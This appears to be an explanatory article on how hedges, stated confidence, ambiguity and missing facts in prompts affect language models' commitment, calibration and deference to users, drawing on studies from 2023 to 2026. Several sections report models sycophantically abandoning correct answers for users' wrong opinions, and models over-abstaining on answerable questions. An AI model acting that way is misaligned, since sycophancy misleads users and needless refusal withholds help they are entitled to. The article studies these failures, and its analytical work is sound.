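# How stated uncertainty and missing information in prompts affect the decisiveness of language models

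## What stated uncertainty is and how decisiveness is measured

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. It assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Prompts often reflect their writers' doubt. A writer may say they are unsure, use an ambiguous word, or leave out a fact on which the answer depends. Researchers test how models respond to such prompts, usually by changing one feature of a prompt and recording whether the model still gives a single answer, how much confidence it expresses, and whether the answer is correct. Models can be too decisive or not decisive enough. A confident dose recommendation can harm a patient whose weight is unknown, and a model that won't answer any question containing "perhaps" is not very useful.

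### One question in four versions

Suppose a user types: "I take one tablet twice a week, and my next appointment is in eight weeks. How many tablets do I need until then?" The prompt gives all the information needed, so a model should answer 16 without hedging.

If a user asks a model to multiply eight by two and adds "I think it's 18, but I'm not sure", the answer is still 16. The addition contains stated uncertainty, which means words or numbers that express how unsure someone is. Stated uncertainty affects how much weight the user's opinion deserves, which is very little here because the model can do the multiplication itself. Changing the answer to 18 just to agree would be sycophancy, a shift toward what the user says or wants at the expense of accuracy. On a question the model can't answer reliably, a pharmacist's "I'm certain" would reasonably count for more than a hesitant guess.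 *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) classifies the phrases people use to express certainty or uncertainty. A hedge ("perhaps", "I think") weakens a claim, and a booster ("certainly", "I am sure") strengthens it. A factive verb such as "realise" presupposes that the claim is true, and an evidential marker ("Wikipedia says") indicates where the claim came from.

If the user writes "biweekly" instead of "twice a week", the answer is either 16 or 4, because some people use the word to mean twice a week and others to mean every two weeks. When a prompt is ambiguous like this, the model should ask which meaning the user intends, or give both answers and state which meaning each assumes. Answering "probably about 16" hides the ambiguity, and averaging the two answers to get 10 would be wrong under either meaning.

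In the last version, the user writes only "I take one tablet twice a week. How many tablets do I need until my next appointment?" The request has one reading, but the date of the appointment is missing. If such appointments are usually four, eight or twelve weeks apart, the model should give some probability to each of 8, 16 and 24 tablets. It can ask for the date or give a rule, two tablets per week. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should decline to answer outright, uses the example of a dog owner who gives the prescribed milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

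Researchers mostly call missing information "underspecification" and distinguish it from ambiguity. *LHAW* (2026), which presents a method for removing information from long tasks, defines an ambiguous request as one with several readings that each lead to a potentially complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that can't be solved until the missing information is supplied. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an exact definition in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* A question has an answer if every combination of values that fits the problem's facts and rules gives the same result for the quantity the user wants, and it is underspecified if two combinations give different results. They then count the smallest number of further facts, k, that would settle the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. For the tablet question, k is 1 if the date is missing and 2 if the dosing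 schedule is missing as well.

A user can also warn that information is missing when it isn't. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added notes such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to 500 medical exam questions without removing anything. The accuracy of the five models they tested (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) barely changed, and GPT-5 stayed between 82% and 84%. That is hard to fault, because the questions were still complete. At most, the warning could justify a lower stated confidence. In a companion experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". This probably doesn't test missing information in the sense used here, because the question still contained all its facts, and a model that could work out the answer might well have replied "none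 of these" if that had been an option.

An older scheme divides uncertainty into epistemic (reducible by learning more) and aleatoric (irreducible). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this scheme breaks down in conversation, and the missing appointment date illustrates why. Uncertainty about the date is irreducible if the model must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask the user. They also show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even outside conversation. For example, a learner might have narrowed the possibilities to two candidates, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the candidates, but close to its minimum if measured by how many candidates remain. Sorting prompts by what is wrong with them avoids this conflict and better fits what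 a model can do next.

Some questions stay open even when the relevant facts are known. For example, a father stops taking his tablets and asks his daughter not to tell her brother. Even if we knew the diagnosis, the father's reasons and the brother's temperament, sensible people might still disagree about whether she should keep the promise, and more facts might not settle it. Kirichenko and colleagues separate "subjective" questions, where the answer depends on personal viewpoint, from questions with a missing fact. When values conflict, there may be no unknown fact to assign probabilities to, so an undecided answer can be a fair report of the disagreement.

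### Three measures of decisiveness

Decisiveness is how far a model settles on one answer, and researchers measure it in three ways that they do not always keep apart.

The commitment rate is the share of responses that give one answer instead of abstaining, asking a question or leaving alternatives open. Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying that nobody could answer the question as posed. The line between committing and abstaining is not obvious. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, so a response that includes caveats or answers only part of the prompt can count as an abstention. Under that definition, "16, assuming your appointment is in eight weeks" could count as either. They used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify the responses, and it was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample.

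Concentration is how much of a model's probability, or of its repeated answers, falls on a single option. Researchers either read the probabilities directly, where the developer exposes them, or put the same question many times and count. The usual summary is entropy. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. At p = 0.5 each term comes to 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, the highest value two options allow. At p = 0.9 the terms are 0.137 and 0.332, which makes 0.469 bits. Low entropy means high concentration.

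The formula gives the same result for 0.9 and 0.1, so entropy does not show which option the model favours. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore tracks two numbers as a model reasons: the probability of the action it eventually takes, and an inverted, normalised entropy to measure overall decisiveness. For example, a model might put 0.9 on waiting and 0.1 on acting halfway through its reasoning, then end up acting. Its entropy at the halfway point was low, but its confidence in the eventual action was only 0.1. The agents in that study switched preference six times on average before settling. Even when the probability of the eventual action was above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was 8.9%.

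Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its answer, in words or as a number. It can differ from the other two measures. For example, a model might put probability 0.55 on 16 tablets and 0.45 on 8, with settings that make it always pick the more probable option. It then answers 16 on every run, so its commitment rate is 100% and its repeated answers look perfectly concentrated, even though the underlying entropy is 0.99 bits, nearly that of a coin toss. It may also say that it is 95% sure. The opposite mismatch can occur too, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on "I need the date" has low entropy but never commits to a number.

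Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared verbal confidence ratings, the probabilities of the answer options and the decision to commit to an answer on the same questions. A model first answered and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow, and later chose between showing its answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Across four models without long reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and two sets of questions, the result was 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal ratings and 0.62 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. The verbal ratings predicted whether the model would later commit better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13, whereas the option probabilities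 had almost no such advantage.

A model could produce that pattern simply by withholding every answer rated below some cut-off. So Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, but its accuracy in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was close to chance. Gemma 4's numerical ratings carried almost no information on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test. More than 98% of them were 100, although none of the four models got even half of the questions right.

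### Acting firmly on a weak belief

One kind of mismatch between the measures is reasonable. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) works through a choice between acting and holding back when an event has probability 0.30. Acting leads to a loss of 20 if the event does not happen, and holding back leads to a loss of 80 if it does. The expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so acting is better even though the event will probably not happen.

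A model that reasons this way should act in all of a hundred runs and, if asked, give the event a 30% probability. The consequences of each choice determine how probable the event must be for acting to be the better option. The model's commitment rate is 100%, the entropy of its choices is zero, and its stated confidence in the event is low, and these results are consistent. It is therefore a mistake to infer a firm belief from a firm decision, or to expect a model that is uncertain about the event to be indecisive. Experimenters need to specify whether a reported confidence concerns the event, the answer or the choice.

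### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is a separate measure of whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is calibrated when about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration describes many answers together, so a single wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated.

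Take three invented models that answer the same ten questions and get eight right each.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on all ten | 8 of 10 | No | 0.20 |
| 80% on all ten | 8 of 10 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% on five, 60% on five | 5 of 5 and 3 of 5 | Yes | 0.12 |

The Brier score in the last column is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers, so lower is better. For the model that always gives 80%, the eight right answers contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the two wrong ones 0.8² = 0.64 each, for a total of 1.60 and an average of 0.16. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.16 if it gives 80% and 0.20 if it gives 100%.

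Two of these models are calibrated, but one is more useful because its confidence helps the user see which answers to check. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the same point about weather forecasts. His original score counts both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have matched that frequency and scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, scored 0.19. Another common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. It is 0.20 for the model whose stated confidence is always 100% and zero for the other two, so it does not show which of those two is more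 useful.

A model can give a calibrated answer when it should instead ask for a missing fact. If 40% of patients in the user's position have their next appointment in eight weeks, then "16, with 40% confidence" is calibrated, but asking for the date is better. Huang and colleagues point out that guessing often succeeds on one clinical dataset, where a 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening description alone. They therefore test every possible hidden answer to a problem, so that a model cannot succeed by always naming the most likely one.

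*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a model needs different internal signals to judge whether an answer is likely to be wrong and whether the question has an answer at all. This held in five fairly small models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2.5-14B. Good calibration on complete questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice an incomplete one.

### Paired prompts and the irrelevant sentence

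To test whether a model notices missing information, researchers use paired prompts, which differ only in the feature under test, so that they can attribute a change in the answer to that feature. But deleting a needed sentence also makes the prompt shorter, leaves it with fewer numbers, and may make it read a little oddly. A model might respond to any of those changes. To check for this, researchers can delete an irrelevant sentence instead and see whether the answer still changes.

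Suppose an experimenter writes 100 problems like the tablet question, each with a needless detail such as "The clinic is 12 kilometres from my house." Every problem comes in three versions: complete, without the needed fact, and without the needless detail. The table gives the commitment rates of three imaginary models.

| | Complete | Needed fact removed | Irrelevant sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
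| Model A | 94% | 38% | 92% |
| Model B | 94% | 38% | 45% |
| Model C | 45% | 38% | 44% |

All three models abstain on 62% of the problems that lack a needed fact, so a test using only those problems would rank them as equals. Adding complete prompts distinguishes Model C, which abstains more than half the time on every kind of prompt. Models A and B still look the same, because both abstain 56 percentage points less often when the prompt is complete. Only removing an irrelevant fact, such as the clinic's distance, separates them. Model A still answers, so its abstentions depend on whether a needed fact is missing. Model B abstains after almost any removal, and comparing only complete prompts with those lacking a needed fact would make this general caution look like good judgment.

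The remaining seven-point difference between Model B's 45% and 38% might suggest slight recognition. Because the prompts are paired, the experimenter can check this by looking only at the problems where the two versions produced different results. If 12 problems changed in one direction and 5 in the other, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so the experimenter would need more problems before drawing a conclusion.

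Standard abstention scores can also miss Model B. Kirichenko and colleagues report recall, the share of unanswerable prompts on which a model abstains. To catch models that abstain too much, they also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. But precision depends on which answerable prompts the test includes. On the complete and gapped problems alone, Models A and B both have a precision of 91%. When the problems with irrelevant removals are included, Model A's precision falls to 82% and Model B's to 50%.

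The control requires deciding which sentences matter. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence containing a number from each of several school mathematics problems and used an automated check to confirm that the problem had become unsolvable. If the problem is still solvable, the sentence is a candidate for the irrelevant removal. They were training small Qwen models to ask for missing facts. To keep the models from learning to ask every time, they included an equal number of complete problems and penalized needless questions. For long tasks, where no simple check exists, *LHAW* sorts removals by their effect on agents in trial runs. A removal is outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail without the information, and the other categories are divergent and benign.

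Experiments with real models show that omitting a single sentence from a training problem can make a model abstain more. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes training a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, on a problem with a missing premise. The model then abstained more on other unanswerable questions. Training on the same problem with that sentence restored and every later word unchanged left abstention near its starting level.

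General caution also occurs in practice. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), 13 models answered questions about radiology reports. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led to 272 new abstentions on questions that did have answers. The withdrawn answers had earlier scored 0.70 on average for overlap with the reference answer, against 0.75 for those the models kept. The difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is no clear evidence that the models were withdrawing their weakest answers, which would have been defensible.

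The answer format can lower commitment in much the same way. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from medical multiple-choice questions and added an option to abstain, separately and together. In most of the models tested, adding the option raised uncertainty far more than removing the details did. An experimenter who offers "I don't know" only with the incomplete questions would therefore see commitment fall and could easily attribute the drop to the missing details.

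## Trivia answers that begin with a hedge or a claim of certainty

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues tested whether hedges and claims of certainty change how well language models answer trivia questions. They wrote a question, added the opening words of an answer, and let the model finish the sentence. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and the model might supply "Paris". Because the hedge is part of the answer, the experiment provides little evidence about how models treat a user's tentative opinion.

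### Fifty ways to open an answer

The researchers collected 50 openings from the linguistics literature, their own brainstorming and paid crowd workers. They classified 31 as weakeners ("Maybe it's", "I wouldn't put money on it but maybe it's") and 18 as strengtheners ("Undoubtedly it's", "I'm certain it's"). The remaining one was a plain "It's". They also noted whether each opening contained a factive verb, indicated where the information came from, named a source or used the first person.

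Some of these labels are debatable. "Wikipedia says it's" counts as a weakener, although many readers would find it reassuring. Eleven of the 18 strengtheners count as factive, including "It must be", which usually marks a guess based on evidence.

Zhou and colleagues took 200 questions each from two standard research collections (TriviaQA and Natural Questions) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 from a list of capital cities, keeping only questions with short, common answers. Their main model was davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, which they ran in February 2023. That summer they added three smaller GPT-3 models (Ada, Babbage and Curie), the instruction-trained text-davinci-003, and GPT-4. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the next ten tokens (words or word fragments).

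Every question had an answer, and the scoring gave no credit for abstaining. The experiment therefore measures accuracy and concentration, but can't show whether a model abstains when it should.

### Factive verbs did most of the damage

Across the four question sets, davinci averaged 47% accuracy when the answer began with a hedge and 40% when it began with a claim of certainty. On TriviaQA, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The largest difference was on capitals, where accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings.

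Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to factive verbs. Their published TriviaQA averages can be used to check this. Davinci scored 39.2% over all 18 strengtheners and 34.7% over the 11 factive ones. If each phrase has equal weight, the other seven averaged (18 × 39.2 − 11 × 34.7) / 7, or about 46.3%, almost the same as the 46.8% for weakeners. The fourth column below gives the same estimate for the other models.

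| Model | All strengtheners | Factive only | Other strengtheners (calculated) | Weakeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Babbage | 25.7% | 23.7% | 28.8% | 27.2% |
| Curie | 31.3% | 29.3% | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| Davinci | 39.2% | 34.7% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 55.5% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 77.1% | 82.8% | 82.2% |

GPT-4's overall gap is only 2.9 percentage points, and it disappears without the factive phrases. Ada, the smallest model, was more accurate with strengtheners than with weakeners, even with the factive phrases included. So there is little sign on TriviaQA that claims of certainty lower accuracy, except in the phrases labelled factive.

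Those phrases probably did worse because a factive verb presupposes what follows. "We realize it's" is a natural way to begin "We realize it's a difficult time", but an odd way to begin an answer to a quiz question. Davinci had evidently learned the capitals, since it named all 53 after other openings. "We realize it's" probably often led it into some other kind of sentence, which the scoring then marked wrong.

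A model can abstain even when its answer begins with a claim of certainty. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, gave text-davinci-003 the opening "It must be", and in one case the model continued with "impossible to answer this question without more information". Such replies were rare with an ordinary prompt and appeared mainly after claims of certainty.

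Presupposing that an answer is true doesn't seem to lower accuracy in itself. The most closely matched prompts in the set, "Wikipedia claims it's" and "Wikipedia confirms it's", differ only in the verb, and only "confirms" presupposes truth. On TriviaQA, davinci scored 57.5% with "claims" and 60% with "confirms". On Natural Questions, the scores were 34% with "claims" and 30% with "confirms". Averaged over all the models and question sets, accuracy was nearly equal, at 40.0% with "claims" and 39.7% with "confirms".

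Naming a source generally helped, even though the models hadn't looked anything up. The six best openings overall all cited Wikipedia or the internet. "I am 100% sure it's" also made the top ten, with 38.5%, while "I think it's" did not.

The results also depend on what the hedges are compared with. With davinci, a plain prompt with no opening phrase scored 62.5% on TriviaQA, and only "Online says it's" beat it. On *Jeopardy!*, the plain prompt scored 45%, while the best of the 50 phrases reached 39%. Several phrases beat the plain prompt on Natural Questions. Averaged over all six models and all four question sets, six phrases did significantly better than the plain prompt. The plain prompt was also not in the overall top ten, which included two phrases with "maybe". The effect of an opening phrase therefore depended on the model and the questions as well as the wording.

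### Numbers in place of words

In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues put percentages into the openings, as in "I'm 90% sure it's". They used seven wordings, seven percentages from 0% to 100%, and 50 questions from each set. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated percentage was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations of wording and question set, the model gave the correct answer a lower probability at 100% than at 90%.

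The percentages matched accuracy poorly. After "I'm 90% sure it's", for example, davinci got 57% of the TriviaQA questions right, and the expected calibration error ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. But the experimenters chose these percentages, so the mismatch is not evidence about how well the model can estimate its own accuracy. A model that can reliably name the capital of France should presumably say "Paris" even after "I'm 10% sure it's". The experiment did not test whether hedges that models choose themselves match their uncertainty.

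### Less concentrated and more often right

Zhou and colleagues found that, among the questions davinci answered correctly, it gave the right answer a slightly lower average probability after weakeners than after strengtheners: 53% against 55% on TriviaQA, 47% against 51% on *Jeopardy!*, and 42% against 45% on Natural Questions. Any gain in accuracy from weakeners therefore does not seem to come from davinci favouring the correct answer more strongly.

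They also calculated the entropy of the alternatives to the model's top answer. It was higher after weakeners on all four sets, so the probability was spread more evenly among these alternatives. The difference was small on TriviaQA (2.98 against 2.92) and larger on capitals (3.08 against 2.88).

An invented example with two questions shows how a model's probabilities can become less concentrated while its accuracy rises. After a strengthener, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first question. On the second, it gives 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to the right one. After a weakener, the right answer gets 0.8 on the first question and 0.45 on the second, where the wrong answer drops to 0.4. The average probability of the top answer falls from 0.75 to 0.625, but the top answer is now right on both questions. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities,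 its expected accuracy rises from 60% to 62.5%.

The example also shows a weakness in the first comparison. After the weakener, the model also answers the second question correctly, which lowers the average probability of its correct answers. This could explain some of the two-to-four-point drop in the real data, because weakeners led to more correct answers, perhaps on harder questions. Comparing only questions that the model got right after both kinds of phrase would avoid this problem.

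The flattening was also less regular in the experiment by Joo and colleagues, who measured entropy over ten repeated answers. On one question set, both hedges produced higher entropy than both claims of certainty. On the other, "I am not sure but it could be" produced the lowest entropy of the four phrases. All four produced higher entropy than the plain prompt, so some of the increase may come from adding any opening phrase.

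### Did the models learn this from web forums?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people write. They counted hedges and certainty phrases in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer websites. Hedges were more common in answers (436 per million words, compared with 222 in questions), while certainty phrases were more common in questions (280 per million words, compared with 104 in answers).

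The researchers also read samples to see how the phrases were used. People asking questions often wrote "I'm sure" while admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering used "I think" to give instructions politely. If this explanation is right, a hedge makes the text look more like the start of a helpful answer, and the model continues it as one.

The counts support only the half of this explanation that concerns hedges. Even without "I think", hedges are more than twice as frequent in answers as in questions. But "I know" makes up 245 of the 280 certainty phrases per million words in questions. Without it, certainty phrases are equally common in questions and answers, at about 34.5 per million words, and "It must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. The count also didn't include "We realize it's" or "We understand it's", and factive phrases of this sort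 were responsible for most of the effect.

A simpler possibility is that models do worse after rare phrases. The researchers tested this using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, as a rough proxy for rarity. Perplexity's correlation with accuracy across the openings was −0.03, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the results. This correlation doesn't test the forum explanation, because a phrase can be common and still occur mostly in questions. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models, some trained on text where hedges appear mainly in questions and others on text where they appear mainly in answers.

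Zhou and colleagues suggest that figurative uses of the number may explain the drop at 100%. They read 100 examples of "100%" in forum posts. In 44 it came with a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong overall result for "I am 100% sure it's".

Later work supports the general idea of imitation but doesn't test this particular effect. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. They examined 18 models whose starting versions hardly used the word. All 18 had improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for correct answers, but 17 of them still hardly used it. When developers instead trained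 models on written examples of reasoning, 13 of 14 picked it up. Models can therefore learn words of doubt from training text, although this doesn't show how those words affect accuracy.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) estimates which training texts most influence the confidence figures that models give for their own answers. In OLMo 2 13B, texts that resembled the request for a confidence rating tended to influence the figures more than texts about the question's subject. The smaller OLMo 2 7B showed the reverse pattern, so imitation of confident language may vary a good deal between models.

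### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the 50-phrase experiment on the chat and reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, still cites the 2023 findings that models are sensitive to such phrases and that phrases expressing high certainty are harmful.

Joo and colleagues tried two hedges and two claims of certainty on 1,997 questions and had people judge the answers. Their experiment is the repeat closest in form to the original, but it used text-davinci-003, which Zhou and colleagues had already tested.

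| Opening | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| "It must be" | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| "Undoubtedly it is" | 35.8% | 57.2% |
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 36.3% | 58.3% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it is" | 35.0% | 54.2% |

The hedges had no general advantage, and the "double check" opening, one of the better phrases in 2023, came last on both sets. Four phrases are too few to overturn the earlier averages, but the result fits the calculation above, in which certainty phrases without factive verbs did about as well as hedges.

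*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested newer models with up to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. It inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into factual statements, such as "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and checked whether the model assigned the true version a higher probability than false ones. "Possibly" tended to improve calibration, because the models were overconfident to begin with. "Certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the instruction-trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, despite its meaning. These results concern calibration, so they don't settle whether the 2023 accuracy gap persists. The models also compared finished sentences instead of writing answers, so a strange opening could not cause an off-topic answer.

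*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) adapted 18 expressions from the 2023 list to test whether ten open-weight models would confirm that a user held a belief the user had just stated. The right reply was "yes" even if the belief was false. In the five largest models, accuracy on false beliefs fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident. The models were often checking whether the belief was true instead of answering the question, which is a different error from failing to recall a trivia answer.

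In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) identified words in models' written reasoning that were associated with high confidence in the final answer, including "maybe" and "perhaps". They then told models either to avoid such words or to use them. In a reasoning version of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 76% to 83% when the model was told to avoid them and to 82% when it was told to use them. Since opposite instructions had nearly the same effect, the words themselves are unlikely to explain the improvement.

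A reasoning model usually works out its answer before it starts the reply the user sees. A hedge at the start of that reply would probably affect the answer less than it did for davinci, which had to answer immediately after the phrase. A retest would need to place the same phrases before the reasoning in some prompts and after it in others.

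## Users who say how sure they are of an answer

The trivia experiment put hedges into the model's own answer. In ordinary use, users more often express the doubt themselves, as in "I think it's Lyon, but I'm not sure". The user's opinion is evidence about the answer, and their confidence suggests how good that evidence is. It is therefore a mistake for a model to ignore users' opinions completely, even though doing so would keep it from looking sycophantic.

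### How much an opinion should count

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each. The user says the answer is B. How far the model should move depends on how often such users are right. If they are right 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random, they name B with probability 0.4 when B is correct and 0.2 when it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance of hearing "B" if that option were correct:

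A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12; B: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08; C and D: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 each

Dividing by the total, 0.24, gives the new probabilities. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for users who are right 80% of the time.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user speaks | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Such users are right 40% of the time | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Such users are right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

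The model should keep answer A if the user has a 40% chance of being right, and switch to B if the chance is 80%. The two answers tie at 50%. A user who is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so their opinion should have no effect. The model should give "I'm not sure" less weight than "I'm certain" to the extent that users who say they're not sure are right less often.

The probabilities should change even when the answer stays the same. The user who says 40% raises the entropy slightly, from 1.57 to 1.63 bits, and the user who says 80% lowers it to 1.08. An experiment that records only the chosen option would miss the increase.

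The result also depends on which wrong answers users choose. If every mistaken user chose B, the opinion of a user who is 80% sure would raise B only to 0.50, with A at 0.375. An opinion can be much stronger evidence on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, because a mistaken user would rarely give that particular answer. With four options, the opinion of a user who is 40% sure doubles the odds of B against A. With 100 equally tempting answers, it would multiply them by 66.

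### Right and wrong hints on 42,000 questions

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how 14 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama 3, Llama 4, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families respond to users' opinions. The models answered 42,608 short factual questions, mostly trivia and school science, first without an opinion, then with a user naming the right answer, and then with a user naming a wrong one. The researchers used 21 wordings for the opinions, varying the user's confidence and expertise, the source of the opinion and the stakes, among other things.

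Many sycophancy tests report only the share of answers that change. Seo and colleagues separated the cases by whether the model's first answer and the user's opinion were each correct.

| Model's answer alone | User names | Changed correctness in |
|---|---|---|
| Right | a wrong answer | 19.5% of cases |
| Right | the right answer | 4.5% |
| Wrong | the right answer | 52.8% |
| Wrong | a wrong answer | 9.6% |

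These averages give nine topics equal weight, although one topic had 52 questions and another had 20,751. Weighting the topics by size would lower the 19.5% to about 18% and the 52.8% to about 51%.

The 4.5% and 9.6% can't reflect deference, because in those cases the model moved away from what the user said or found an answer the user hadn't given. Extra text in a prompt evidently changes some answers by itself, which may also account for part of the 19.5%. A few of the "wrong" opinions were also debatable. Models deferred unusually often on a question about what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For questions like this, the "wrong" opinion was sometimes just a broader or narrower category than the expected answer.

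The four rates can be used to estimate whether the models would be more accurate without users' opinions. On their own, the models answered an average of about 57% of the questions correctly. A correct opinion therefore raises accuracy by 0.43 × 0.528 − 0.57 × 0.045, or about 0.20, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.57 × 0.195 − 0.43 × 0.096, or about 0.07. Including opinions in prompts would improve accuracy overall if users were right more than about a quarter of the time. The true threshold is probably higher, since users tend to be right on easy questions, which the models can answer without help.

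Of the 21 wordings, "I am not very sure that the answer is X" moved the models' answers towards X the least, whether X was right or wrong. On the hardest questions, accuracy with a right hint was 38% after this wording and about 50% after a plain "I think the answer is X". Under Bayes' rule, a less certain hint should have less influence, so the doubt did affect the models' answers in some way. But the wording doesn't make clear that the user favours X and can also mean that they doubt it, so "I think it's X, but I'm not very sure" would have been a cleaner test.

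The largest effect came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. The next strongest wording, which attributed X to an unnamed expert, lowered it by 0.16. The literal answer to "What do we think the answer is?" is X, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have changed the task. On the hardest questions with a right hint, accuracy reached 70% with this wording, but only 50–52% with "I think" and with "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" So asking what "we" think probably matters more than presenting the opinion as shared.

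Users' claims about their own expertise hardly affected accuracy, which differed by at most 0.02 between users who said they were experts in the area, experts in another area, or not experts at all. Some scepticism about self-declared experts is sensible, but it is harder to justify giving almost as much weight to someone who admits to knowing little about the subject.

The models gave up right answers much more often on the hardest questions (43.8%) than on easy ones (12.2%). Larger models gave up fewer right answers, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors when the user named another wrong answer. Opinions also made the models more decisive on the hardest questions, where the average log probability of a model's answer rose by 0.076 after a right opinion and 0.062 after a wrong one. It barely changed on the easiest questions. A model that can't tell whether an opinion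 is right may reasonably become more confident after receiving it, but that confidence is then little help to a user who was wrong.

### How sure the model was to begin with

In the Bayesian example, the user's opinion has to shift the probabilities a lot to change the answer, because A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.2. If A started at 0.35 and B at 0.3, the opinion of the user who is 40% sure would be enough. A model should therefore adopt the user's answer more often on questions where its own probabilities are spread out.

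In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 and six open-weight models of 24 to 70 billion parameters, using difficult multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of the answers. They then asked the model to choose between its original answer and a new option, which was always wrong. The table gives some of the switch rates.

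| Model and subject | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medical diagnosis | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |

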